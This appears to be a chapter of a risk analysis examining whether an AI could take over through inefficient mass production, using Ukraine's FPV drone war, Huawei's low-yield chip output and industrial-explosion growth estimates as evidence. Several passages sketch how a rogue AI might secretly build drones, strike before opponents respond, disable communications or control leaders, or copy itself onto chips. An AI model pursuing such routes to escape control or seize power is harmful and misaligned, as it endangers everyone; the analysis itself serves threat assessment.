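The V-2 was complicated and did little damage for its price. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, are cheap, crude and unreliable, and both armies use them by the million. An FPV drone is a small aircraft with four propellers that carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and usually flies only once, straight into its target. Its operator steers it through goggles that show the view from its camera. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes an exceptionally good return on one of these drones.

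Germany's jets broke down often and Germany could keep few of them flying, so their failure is weak evidence of how an unreliable weapon would do in large numbers. The war in Ukraine is better evidence because both sides have many such weapons.

### Millions of drones a year

At the end of 2023, President Zelensky announced a plan to make about a million drones. In November 2026, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) gives a lower figure of 6 to 7 million. Zelensky claims that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants it to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026,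 *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

These numbers are rough, because private firms, charities and several parts of the government all supply drones and nobody keeps a complete count, but they are clearly rising. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025.

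Russia's output is similar, if Ukrainian intelligence is right that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff estimates that this is about 3 million more than in 2025. The European Union's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, expects Russia to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (quoted in Билык (2026), *20 миллионов дронов*).

Drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and around 80% in 2025, according to a finding by the French Institute of International Relations cited by Euromaidan Press (2026). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026. The ministry has an interest in a high number, but it says it has video of every case.

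If Firsov's estimate is also right, Ukraine made about 23 FPVs for each of those casualties. The ratio is rough because other kinds of drone caused some of the casualties and many FPVs attacked vehicles, guns and supplies. At $400 each, 23 FPVs cost about $9,200.

### How many drones does one hit take?

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas region. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that in 43% of the team's sorties the drone hit the intended target and exploded properly. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. In about 10%, the drone reached the target but did not explode. Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones accounted for at least 6%. That leaves roughly a tenth for flat batteries, missed targets and collisions with trees or power lines.

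These figures cover only drones that took off. About a quarter of the drones never did, because of a fault that crews usually discovered while preparing for launch. Crews could repair some of these and stripped many of the rest for parts. The team also had to refuse some missions because of weather, technical problems or jamming. Counting those missions as failures lowers the success rate to between 20% and 30%.

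A much larger count gives almost the same rate as that one team's experience, which could easily have been unusual. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 64,807 targets in about 151,500 strike missions in October 2026, also 43%, according to h.ua's *Рекордний жовтень для Сил безпілотних систем України* (2026). The match is partly luck, since the October count includes other types of drone and the force was reporting on its own performance.

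Jajcay's figures are enough to work out what a steady campaign requires. If a quarter of drones cannot fly and 43% of the others succeed, then 0.75 × 0.43, or about 32%, of the drones delivered produce a hit. One hit therefore takes about 3.1 drones. An army that wants 50,000 hits a month needs about 155,000 drones a month, which would cost $62 million at $400 each. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

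| Assumption | Drones per success | Drones a month for 50,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's figures | 3.1 | 155,000 |
| Every drone can take off | 2.3 | 116,000 |
| The enemy has no jammers | 2.1 | 107,000 |
| Only strikes that no other weapon could make count | 27 | 1,330,000 |

The third row assumes that the drones lost to jamming would otherwise have done as well as the rest. The last row assumes that 5% of the team's sorties achieved something only an FPV could do, since Jajcay puts the share in single digits. Most of the sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Commanders often sent FPVs because they had them, even though a mortar shell costs less than $100 and works in fog, in darkness and under jamming.

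Ukraine makes an estimated 8 to 9 million FPV drones a year, or about 700,000 a month. That is several times the number needed for 50,000 ordinary hits, but only about half the number needed for 50,000 strikes of the most useful kind. Ukraine can therefore sustain the drones' high failure rate, but much of the output goes to work that simpler weapons could have done.

### Small workshops and Chinese parts

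Countless assembly lines in Ukraine build drones from cheap commercial components, and a single army unit may get its drones from many of them, which is one reason so many drones are faulty. But a workshop is a smaller target than a power station such as Zaporizhzhia, and losing one hardly affects total production. Tollast (2025) adds in *Drones*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, that the designs are often modular, so makers can swap parts when one becomes scarce or stops working well against the enemy.

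Larger factories also make drones. Germany has paid for 50,000 from the company that made the one in Chiu's report. Long-range drones are more like small aeroplanes and suit big plants better. Ukraine makes about 300 of these a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could provide bodies for 28,000 more long-range drones a year. That would raise Russia's output by 78%, but only by 2029, which suggests that expanding a large plant is slow even for a government at war.

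Neither country makes most of the parts for its small drones. Tollast finds that China supplies about 80% of the world market for these drones and their components. It dominates production of their motor magnets and basic chips and sensors, and is a major source of batteries. In December 2024 China withheld batteries from the American drone maker Skydio, and it has since restricted Ukraine's access to magnets while sending more components to Russia. Some parts cost up to ten times as much from other countries. The US Army's 2026 budget included packs of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846 each. That is about $5,800 a drone, more than 14 times the price of the one that destroyed the helicopter.

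Fibre-optic cable became another bottleneck. Some FPVs trail a cable back to the operator instead of using radio, so the enemy cannot jam them. In 2025 Jajcay reported that the cable roughly doubled the price of a drone and was always in short supply. The shortage had evidently eased by September 2026, at least for Ukraine's National Guard. Fibre-optic drones then made up 70% of the drones it used, up from about a fifth earlier, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*.

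Drone assembly in Ukraine is crude, but it depends on some of the most efficient factories in the world, which were already making motors, magnets and batteries for civilian customers. This weakens the drone war as an example of succeeding without efficient mass production. An AI that lost these suppliers would have to make magnets and chips itself, which a workshop with soldering irons cannot do.

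### Shells took longer

An artillery shell is a steel case full of explosive, and armies have mass-produced shells for well over a century. Yet Western output rose slowly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Before the invasion, the United States made about 14,000 shells a month in the standard 155-millimetre size. The army later aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. By the summer of 2025, three and a half years after the invasion, output had nearly tripled to about 40,000 a month, and the army had moved the target to 2026.

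In March 2023, the European Union promised to send Ukraine a million shells within 12 months. It delivered about half by the deadline and didn't reach a million until late 2024, even though some of the shells came from existing stocks.

Russia had kept more of its old arms plants and expanded faster. NATO estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about 3 million artillery munitions a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Russia was still short of shells. Its defence ministry reportedly wanted 5.6 million for 2025, far more than its factories were expected to make, and Russia bought millions from North Korea.

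Ukraine's drone output rose from a target of one million to perhaps eight million in three years, even though drones are more complicated than shells. This is most likely because drone makers could buy parts from a large civilian industry. Only armies buy shells, and Western countries had closed many of their shell and explosives plants after the Cold War. To make more shells, they had to order heavy presses, build chemical plants and persuade companies that demand would last.

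A weapon's simplicity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could get large numbers of it. A better guide is whether somebody already makes the parts in bulk. This supports the pessimists when the parts are things like electric motors, which are already made in vast quantities, and the sceptics when the parts are not made in bulk.

### Copying and countermeasures

In the first weeks of the invasion, Ukrainian soldiers dropped grenades from Chinese camera drones onto Russian columns. The Russians had little defence and often did not know they were under attack until a grenade exploded. Ukraine lost this advantage as Russia adopted the same drones and each side learned to interfere with the other's drones and copied the other's remedies. Tollast notes that Ukrainian makers had long worked the way the Chinese drone industry does, where a new design could take 90 days. Western firms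 often could not keep up, because a changed antenna might take months to arrive from abroad.

Expensive weapons also became less effective. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises figures that Ukraine's armed forces gave RUSI on Western-supplied guided rockets. Nearly 70% hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025. An attack that needed three rockets in 2022 would have needed about 26 at the 2025 rate. An army can make up for such a decline in $400 drones by sending more, but it soon runs out of guided rockets.

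The contest over long-range drones shows the same pattern. According to that report's headline, only about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported in June 2026 that the success rate of the FP-1, one of the main models, might be recovering after a long, steep decline. Even so, Plichta's *Precise mass in action*, which studied Ukraine's campaign up to January 2025, concluded that it had severely harmed Russia despite the drones' vulnerability.

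Russia has also relied on numbers. On 9 July 2025 it reportedly launched 728 drones and decoys in one attack. Yasir Atalan, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told United24 Media that launches on this scale saturate the defences, so a larger share gets through. Russia then introduced faster drones with jet engines. By September 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 55% of them, and Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026). A month later Ukraine's interception rate had risen again, according to Euronews (*Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*, 2026).

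An AI that spent a year secretly building a million identical drones might find that they worked far less well after the first few weeks of war, once the enemy had developed countermeasures. It would then need factories that could change the design and keep delivering drones during the war. The countermeasures would not matter if the AI could win in those first weeks.

### An enemy that could not respond

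Drones have made attacking extremely dangerous, and neither army has gained a decisive advantage. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers at the start of the war and now have two to four, because drones find and catch almost anyone who moves. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia's spring offensive in 2026 achieved "literally nothing". But Ukraine has not driven the Russians out. By the ministry's count, drones killed or wounded between about 26,000 and 34,000 Russian soldiers each month from January to September (h.ua, *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових*, 2026).

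The sceptics can point out that more than 15 million FPV drones a year between two armies have produced something close to a stalemate. The pessimists can answer that a stalemate is to be expected when both sides have roughly equal numbers. Firsov thinks Ukraine could turn the war if Europe tripled its support, which implies that large numbers would be decisive if only one side had them. The pessimists are right that equality explains a lot. Both countries could buy parts from China, replace their losses and counter each new design within months.

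A less prepared opponent would do much worse. Tollast writes that Britain received 3,000 FPVs in August 2025 and that the US military ordered 10,000 that year. At Ukrainian loss rates, either supply would last only a few days. Defences against drones were probably no more plentiful. A country in that position would resemble the Russian columns of early 2022, but unlike them it might not have time to learn.

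The worked example suggests that the enemy's inability to respond would matter more than better hit rates. Taking away the enemy's jammers helps somewhat, reducing the number of drones per hit from 3.1 to 2.1. But an enemy that cannot respond also does not spread its forces out, shoot back at the launch crews, bomb the workshops or build millions of drones of its own. Each hit is then a permanent loss, so even a modest monthly output would eventually add up to victory.

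It is harder to judge how long an enemy would stay helpless. Ukraine took about three years to go from planning a million drones to making several million, with foreign money and while under attack. A larger economy could probably go faster, especially if it controlled the supply of parts. An AI would need to strike before its opponents armed themselves, and the war has given every army a reason to start. China had reportedly ordered a million small drones for delivery by 2026. An AI could also keep its opponents from responding by disabling their communications or controlling their leaders, but then those methods would have made the takeover possible, and the drones would only complete it.

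Small drones have two further limits that would remain even if the enemy did not respond. First, the operators Jajcay described were often up to 10 kilometres from the target, so an attacker would need people or machines close to every place it wanted to hit. Software could replace the operators, but the drones, batteries and explosives would still have to reach the launch sites. Second, drones are much better at stopping an army from taking ground than at taking it themselves. Firsov points out that Russia keeps sending infantry to be killed because only infantry can capture territory. To capture territory, an AI would also need soldiers, either human allies or robots that somebody would first have to build.

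## Huawei's AI chips: production at low yield

Ukraine's drone workshops can be crude because efficient factories elsewhere make their motors and chips. But American export controls have largely cut off Huawei, a Chinese technology company, from the most efficient chip factories. It now relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which by most estimates has had to scrap more than half of the large AI chips it started making. Huawei has still shipped hundreds of thousands of AI processors a year, so it is a good current test of brute-force production in an advanced industry.

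### Printing fine patterns with older machines

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193. According to LaPedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses DUV machines with a technique called multiple patterning. When a pattern is too dense to print at once, SMIC splits it into several sparser patterns and prints them on the same layer one after another. It began making 7-nanometre chips this way in 2023, five years after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. (The number is the name of a generation of chips, and a smaller one means more densely packed circuits.)

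The extra steps reduce both throughput and yield. A layer that needs four exposures uses about four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one. Each exposure has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, and each requires more coating, etching and cleaning, any of which can ruin a chip. If a process had 50 extra steps and each spoiled 1% of the chips, together they would spoil about 40%.

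*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) argues that an older ASML machine still allowed into China can make 7-nanometre chips, and probably finer ones, if somebody ignores or subsidises the poor throughput and yield. This brute-force production still uses some of the most precise machines ever built, many of which Chinese firms buy abroad. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt new American export controls six months late or never, and Chinese firms use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. SMIC's wasteful production therefore depends partly on a stock of foreign machines.

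### Why large chips fail more often

An AI processor contains one or more large pieces of silicon, called dies, that do the calculations. One speck of dust can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is:

Y = e^(−AD)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of the die, D is the average number of defects per unit area, and e is about 2.718. A times D is the average number of defects on a die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

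Suppose D is 0.3 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. Dies of that size would have two defects on average, and only about 14% would have none. The Ascend 950, which Huawei began mass-producing in early 2026, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. These would have 1.2 defects on average and a yield of about 30%.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.15 defects per cm² |
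|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 mm² | 66% | 81% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 30% | 55% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 14% | 37% |
| Largest die that machines can print | 850 mm² | 8% | 28% |

A standard wafer has room for roughly 106 of the 910C's dies or 177 of the 950's smaller ones, ignoring waste around the edge. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, about 14 of the large dies or 53 of the small ones would be usable. Each small die does less work, but a wafer of them provides 2.2 times as much usable silicon.

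The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably moved to smaller dies because of yield. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950. In a similar example from Epoch, a process that yields 70% for the phone processor would yield only 12% for an 800 mm² die. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, so 0.3 is a reasonable illustrative value.

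Huawei gave up some computing power per chip to get this yield. On paper, a 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, while the older 910C has about four-fifths. But if both had the same density of defects, a wafer of 950 dies would provide about 13 H100s' worth of computing power, against about six from a wafer of 910C dies. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process, which may well have a higher density of defects.

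### Estimates from 15% to 70%

Most published estimates of SMIC's yields come from unnamed sources or financial analysts, and they disagree. In November 2024, Reuters reported a yield of around 20% for the 910C and around 50% for its predecessor, the 910B, according to Design & Reuse. Three months later, the Financial Times reported nearly 40% for the 910C and a target of 60%, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Wccftech quotes an estimate by the Japanese bank Mizuho of about 30% for SMIC in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of only about 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, using the same process as for the 910C.

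LaPedus quotes two further estimates from 2025. In a discussion of supplies for Huawei's phones, Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thought SMIC's 7-nanometre yields had risen from under 40% in 2023 to between 60% and 70%. The consultant Sam Wang estimated yields of 25% to 46% for three Huawei chips: a phone processor and two AI processors of different sizes. For SMIC's next process, which is close to 5 nanometres, Wang estimated 15% to 36%, and Sankar put the trial production line's yield below 20%.

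Die size explains some of the disagreement. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the phone processor's yield would be 66%, in the middle of Sankar's range, while the yield of the 910C's larger die would be only 14%. The sources may also define yield differently. A 910C combines two 910B dies. If half of those dies worked and Huawei paired them without testing, only a quarter of the processors would have two working dies, which is close to Reuters' 20%. A maker can also sell some partly faulty dies as slower products and count them as good. But Wang's and Sankar's figures for phone chips are so far apart that different definitions probably don't explain the gap.

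By 2026 the outlook had improved. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) forecast that smaller dies and advanced packaging would let Chinese firms make commercially viable chips in large volumes at reasonable yields.

### Who pays for the waste?

Reuters reported that advanced chips need a yield above 70% to be commercially viable, yet Huawei planned to mass-produce the 910C at 20%. A company with a 20% yield pays for five dies to get one good one, so each good die costs it 3.5 times as much as it would at 70%. Its customers would normally switch to a cheaper competitor.

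Huawei's customers had few alternatives because the United States had restricted Nvidia's sales to China and Chinese officials had urged large buyers to rely less on Nvidia. The Financial Times reported that Ascend production became profitable at a yield of about 40%, far below the supposed threshold. Cambricon also returned to profit. Tom's Hardware reported that demand raised the price of one version of the 950 by about 20% in 2026.

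The silicon is also a fairly small part of the price. If SMIC charged $15,000 for a wafer and only 14 of its dies worked, the two dies in a 910C would cost about $2,100. Epoch assumes a price of around $20,000 for the better version of the 950. At that price, a buyer that badly needs computing power can pay for many defective dies.

A government has a further reason to accept losses from a wasteful factory. Like a commercial firm, it can compare the factory's cost with the price of buying the same goods elsewhere, but it also has to consider that the seller might refuse. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, made this case in *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a summary issued by the company. He said that Chinese chips might be less advanced, but "at least their supply is assured".

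China's central and local governments are pressing chipmakers to expand. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China wants to raise its output of advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, to 100,000 within one to two years. According to the same report, it is doubtful that China can get enough equipment to do this.

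### A quarter of the units, under 4% of the computing power

Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI processors in 2025. The market research firm IDC counted 812,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). For 2026, Epoch's median estimate is 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The Wall Street Journal has also reported 1.5 million for Huawei. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, said Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, including some already in storage. That would be enough for only 800,000 processors with two dies each.

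Epoch then converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Huawei's 1.5 million processors come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many processors as Nvidia, and each has on average about 15% of the computing power, so Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, that figure reaches only 6%.

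These are figures on paper, and other measures give different results. Epoch assumes that the better 950 costs half as much as Nvidia's B300. It moves data to and from its memory half as fast, so the two chips are equal in memory speed per dollar. In practice, Huawei probably does worse than the 4% suggests, because its software is much less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend processors, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run. Xu said in September 2026 that tests of training on the new 950 were going well.

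### Memory is a tighter limit than yield

Poor yield at SMIC is not the main limit on Huawei's output. Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. If 30% of the dies work and a fifth of the processors fail during packaging, SMIC would need between 4,000 and 5,000 wafers a month to make them. At a 10% yield, it would need about 13,000. Nikkei puts SMIC's advanced capacity at just under 20,000 wafers a month, which would be enough even then, though it would leave much less for phones. Patel and colleagues put it far higher, at 45,000 by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

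Epoch finds that Huawei runs short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) first, as do Patel and colleagues. An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, and HBM supplies that data very quickly from a stack of memory dies next to the main dies. Stacking makes the yield problem worse. If each layer had a 95% chance of working, and one bad layer ruined the stack, about 66% of eight-layer stacks would work and only 54% of twelve-layer ones. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to mass-produce HBM in 2026.

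Huawei had stockpiled components in advance. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that Chinese buyers acquired 13 million stacks of HBM. South Korea's Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between the US announcing controls on HBM and enforcing them. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore weaker evidence for low-yield production than it first appears, because many of the dies came from TSMC's efficient factories and most of the memory came from South Korea.

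Epoch models the stockpile of foreign parts as fully used up in 2026. It estimates Huawei's production that year as follows:

| Processor | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the units, which provide more than 40% of the computing power, depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

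The 750,000 units in the first row are an example of substitution. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million processors in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei used it in a processor designed for the stage when a model reads a user's request, which needs a lot of calculation but less fetching of data. It kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has to fetch data faster. As Olson found with wartime blockades, losing an apparently essential good did less damage than outsiders expected.

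Switching to Chinese-made HBM has not removed the limit on Huawei's output, which would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only that memory. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is growing fast. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier. Higher memory prices account for part of the increase.

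### Connecting many weaker processors

Huawei also compensates for weak processors by connecting more of them. In Nvidia's current systems, the fastest network joins 72 processors in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 across 16 racks. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had the full 384 processors, they would contain at least 384,000 in total.

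The next system can in principle connect 8,192 processors, though the one Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024. Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors. If these were all 950s, they would have the computing power of nearly 130,000 H100s. Epoch considers Huawei most competitive in large systems.

Large systems of weaker processors are still an expensive substitute for better processors. In a system of 8,192 processors, distant ones share links that can become congested, so programmers must keep most communication between neighbouring processors. More processors also need more switches and optical links, which use electricity and break down. Epoch says Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well its largest systems perform despite these problems. But customers are using the systems, so a yield that most chipmakers would find unacceptable did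 not prevent Huawei from building computers on a very large scale.

### A rival that keeps improving

Huawei nearly doubled its number of units between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch expects Nvidia's output to roughly double every year too, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Huawei's output is 4% of Nvidia's and would have to double every year just to stay at 4%. If Nvidia's output stayed flat, Huawei would catch up in less than five years by doubling every year.

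Nvidia's individual processors are improving too. In one common type of low-precision calculation, its B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The gap may turn out smaller, because the first version of the next Ascend, the 960, is due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of the earlier schedule, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei plans, the gap would be about nine times, which is still larger than it is now.

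More memory alone would not close the gap either. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

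### When is 4% enough?

A small share of a very large total of computing power can be enough for an AI that only has to run. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, enough for 20 copies of the human-level AI that Karnofsky imagined. At their theoretical speed, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents could therefore run about 17 million copies. Real systems are much slower, but even a tenth as many copies would outnumber the US armed forces on active duty.

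The same hardware looks much worse in a race to train the first such AI. Running at full speed, Huawei's 2026 output of chips would take about 18 years to perform Karnofsky's 10^30 training operations, while Nvidia's would take about eight months. A rogue AI that had already copied itself onto Huawei's chips could avoid this disadvantage, because somebody else would have done the training.

It would also matter who controlled the other 96%. Rivals could run about 25 copies of an AI for each one on Huawei's hardware, and use them to search for intruders, design weapons and plan a defence. To gain a decisive advantage over them, an AI would need to use its share far more effectively. But 4% under a single command could be much more dangerous if rivals did not know they were in a contest, or if their processors were divided among many companies that did not cooperate. That share could also be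 enough for a government that wanted AI for surveillance or a coup at home, where Nvidia's foreign customers would not be its opponents.

Weapons and robots need far fewer large dies than data centres. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a simple 50 mm² control chip would have a yield of about 86%. Low yield on large dies is therefore a serious obstacle to producing computing power, but a much smaller one to producing drone electronics.

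Four per cent would be least adequate if an enemy could destroy the processors. Huawei is testing a cluster of 256,000 processors, which would be a sixth of its estimated production for 2026 and might all be at one site. That year, Huawei would have enough Chinese HBM to make only about 240,000 replacements of the kind it uses for training, and it would already have used up the stockpile of foreign HBM that covered earlier shortages.

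## Robots that build robots: how inefficiency affects growth

Huawei can keep making chips despite scrapping many of its dies because other companies keep supplying it with equipment, electricity and memory. An industry in which robots build more robots would have to supply most of its own inputs, so any waste would leave it with fewer machines for further growth. But if such an industry worked well enough, it could start small and still outgrow every country that relied on human workers. Writers on AI call this an industrial explosion. An AI that controlled one could mass-produce whatever it needed.

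### Three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar expect physical industry to speed up in three stages. At first, people still do the manual work, but AI directs them. Workers might carry phones or other sensors so an AI could watch them work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar guess this could raise output about tenfold. Individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms three times as much, and the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs and switched.

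The threefold gain for firms looks too high because it would require AI to bring an average firm up to the level of the best. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in the third part of the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. The rest of the gap comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

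In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A network of factories could make every part of every machine in the network, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things and might double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they can't do industrial work such as building a power station.

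The second stage matters most here, because it needs no new physics. The world's robots last took six years to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long robots that built each other would take, if they used today's technology and had plenty of AI to control them:

- In 2022 American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of it had been new buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
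- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But a fast-growing robot workforce also has to build new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Using AI for the design and office work brings it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their appendix ends with the more cautious phrase "a few years". They also expect growth to accelerate as makers gain experience, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings of one year each, the next three would take 18 months in total.

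### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a much more detailed estimate. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human mental work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. For aluminium smelting, for example, they list purchases of electricity, ore and machining. Companion tables show the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

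Once robots replace workers, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines, which can be calculated from the tables. For example, an imaginary economy has only two industries, steelworks and machine factories. Each machine contains two tonnes of steel. A steelworks needs half a machine for every tonne it makes in a year, and a machine factory needs half a machine for every machine it makes in a year. To make 100 machines a year, the economy needs 100 machines in its steelworks and 50 in its machine factories. If a tenth of these 150 wear out each year, 15 of the new machines replace them and the other 85 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at a rate of 85/150, or about 0.57 a year, and doubles in about 1.2 years.

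Binder does the same for all the industries together and finds the mix that lets every one of them grow at the same, fastest possible rate. For each good, this has to be true:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + (growth rate × equipment needed)

The result is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts it at 0.56 a year if plants keep their current hours, which means doubling in 1.2 years. Running plants around the clock raises the rate to 0.79 and shortens the doubling time to under 11 months. More expensive mining and energy, along with construction delays, bring the doubling time back up to 1.2 years. If people also consumed a large part of the output, it would be about 2.2 years.

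The American economy grows far more slowly today because extra factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out.

Binder says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, because they are a small part of total output. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Most of the work goes into making factories, metals and machine tools.

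But "significantly" is a matter of judgement. In Binder's own tables, making robots ten times as expensive and requiring ten times as much computing reduces the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 per year, which raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is a modest change for tenfold increases, but it compounds. After ten years, an economy would be about 270 times its original size at the higher rate and 27 times at the lower.

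### Why the first doubling is slow

The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculation makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, whereas today's makes mostly consumer goods and services. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift from today's economy to the fastest-growing one while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest to expand because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of expensive equipment.

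Binder treats utilities as the best measure of the economy's size. Utilities take 4.3 years to double if plants keep their present hours. Running the plants around the clock would cut this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it back to about four. The second doubling takes only about two more years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

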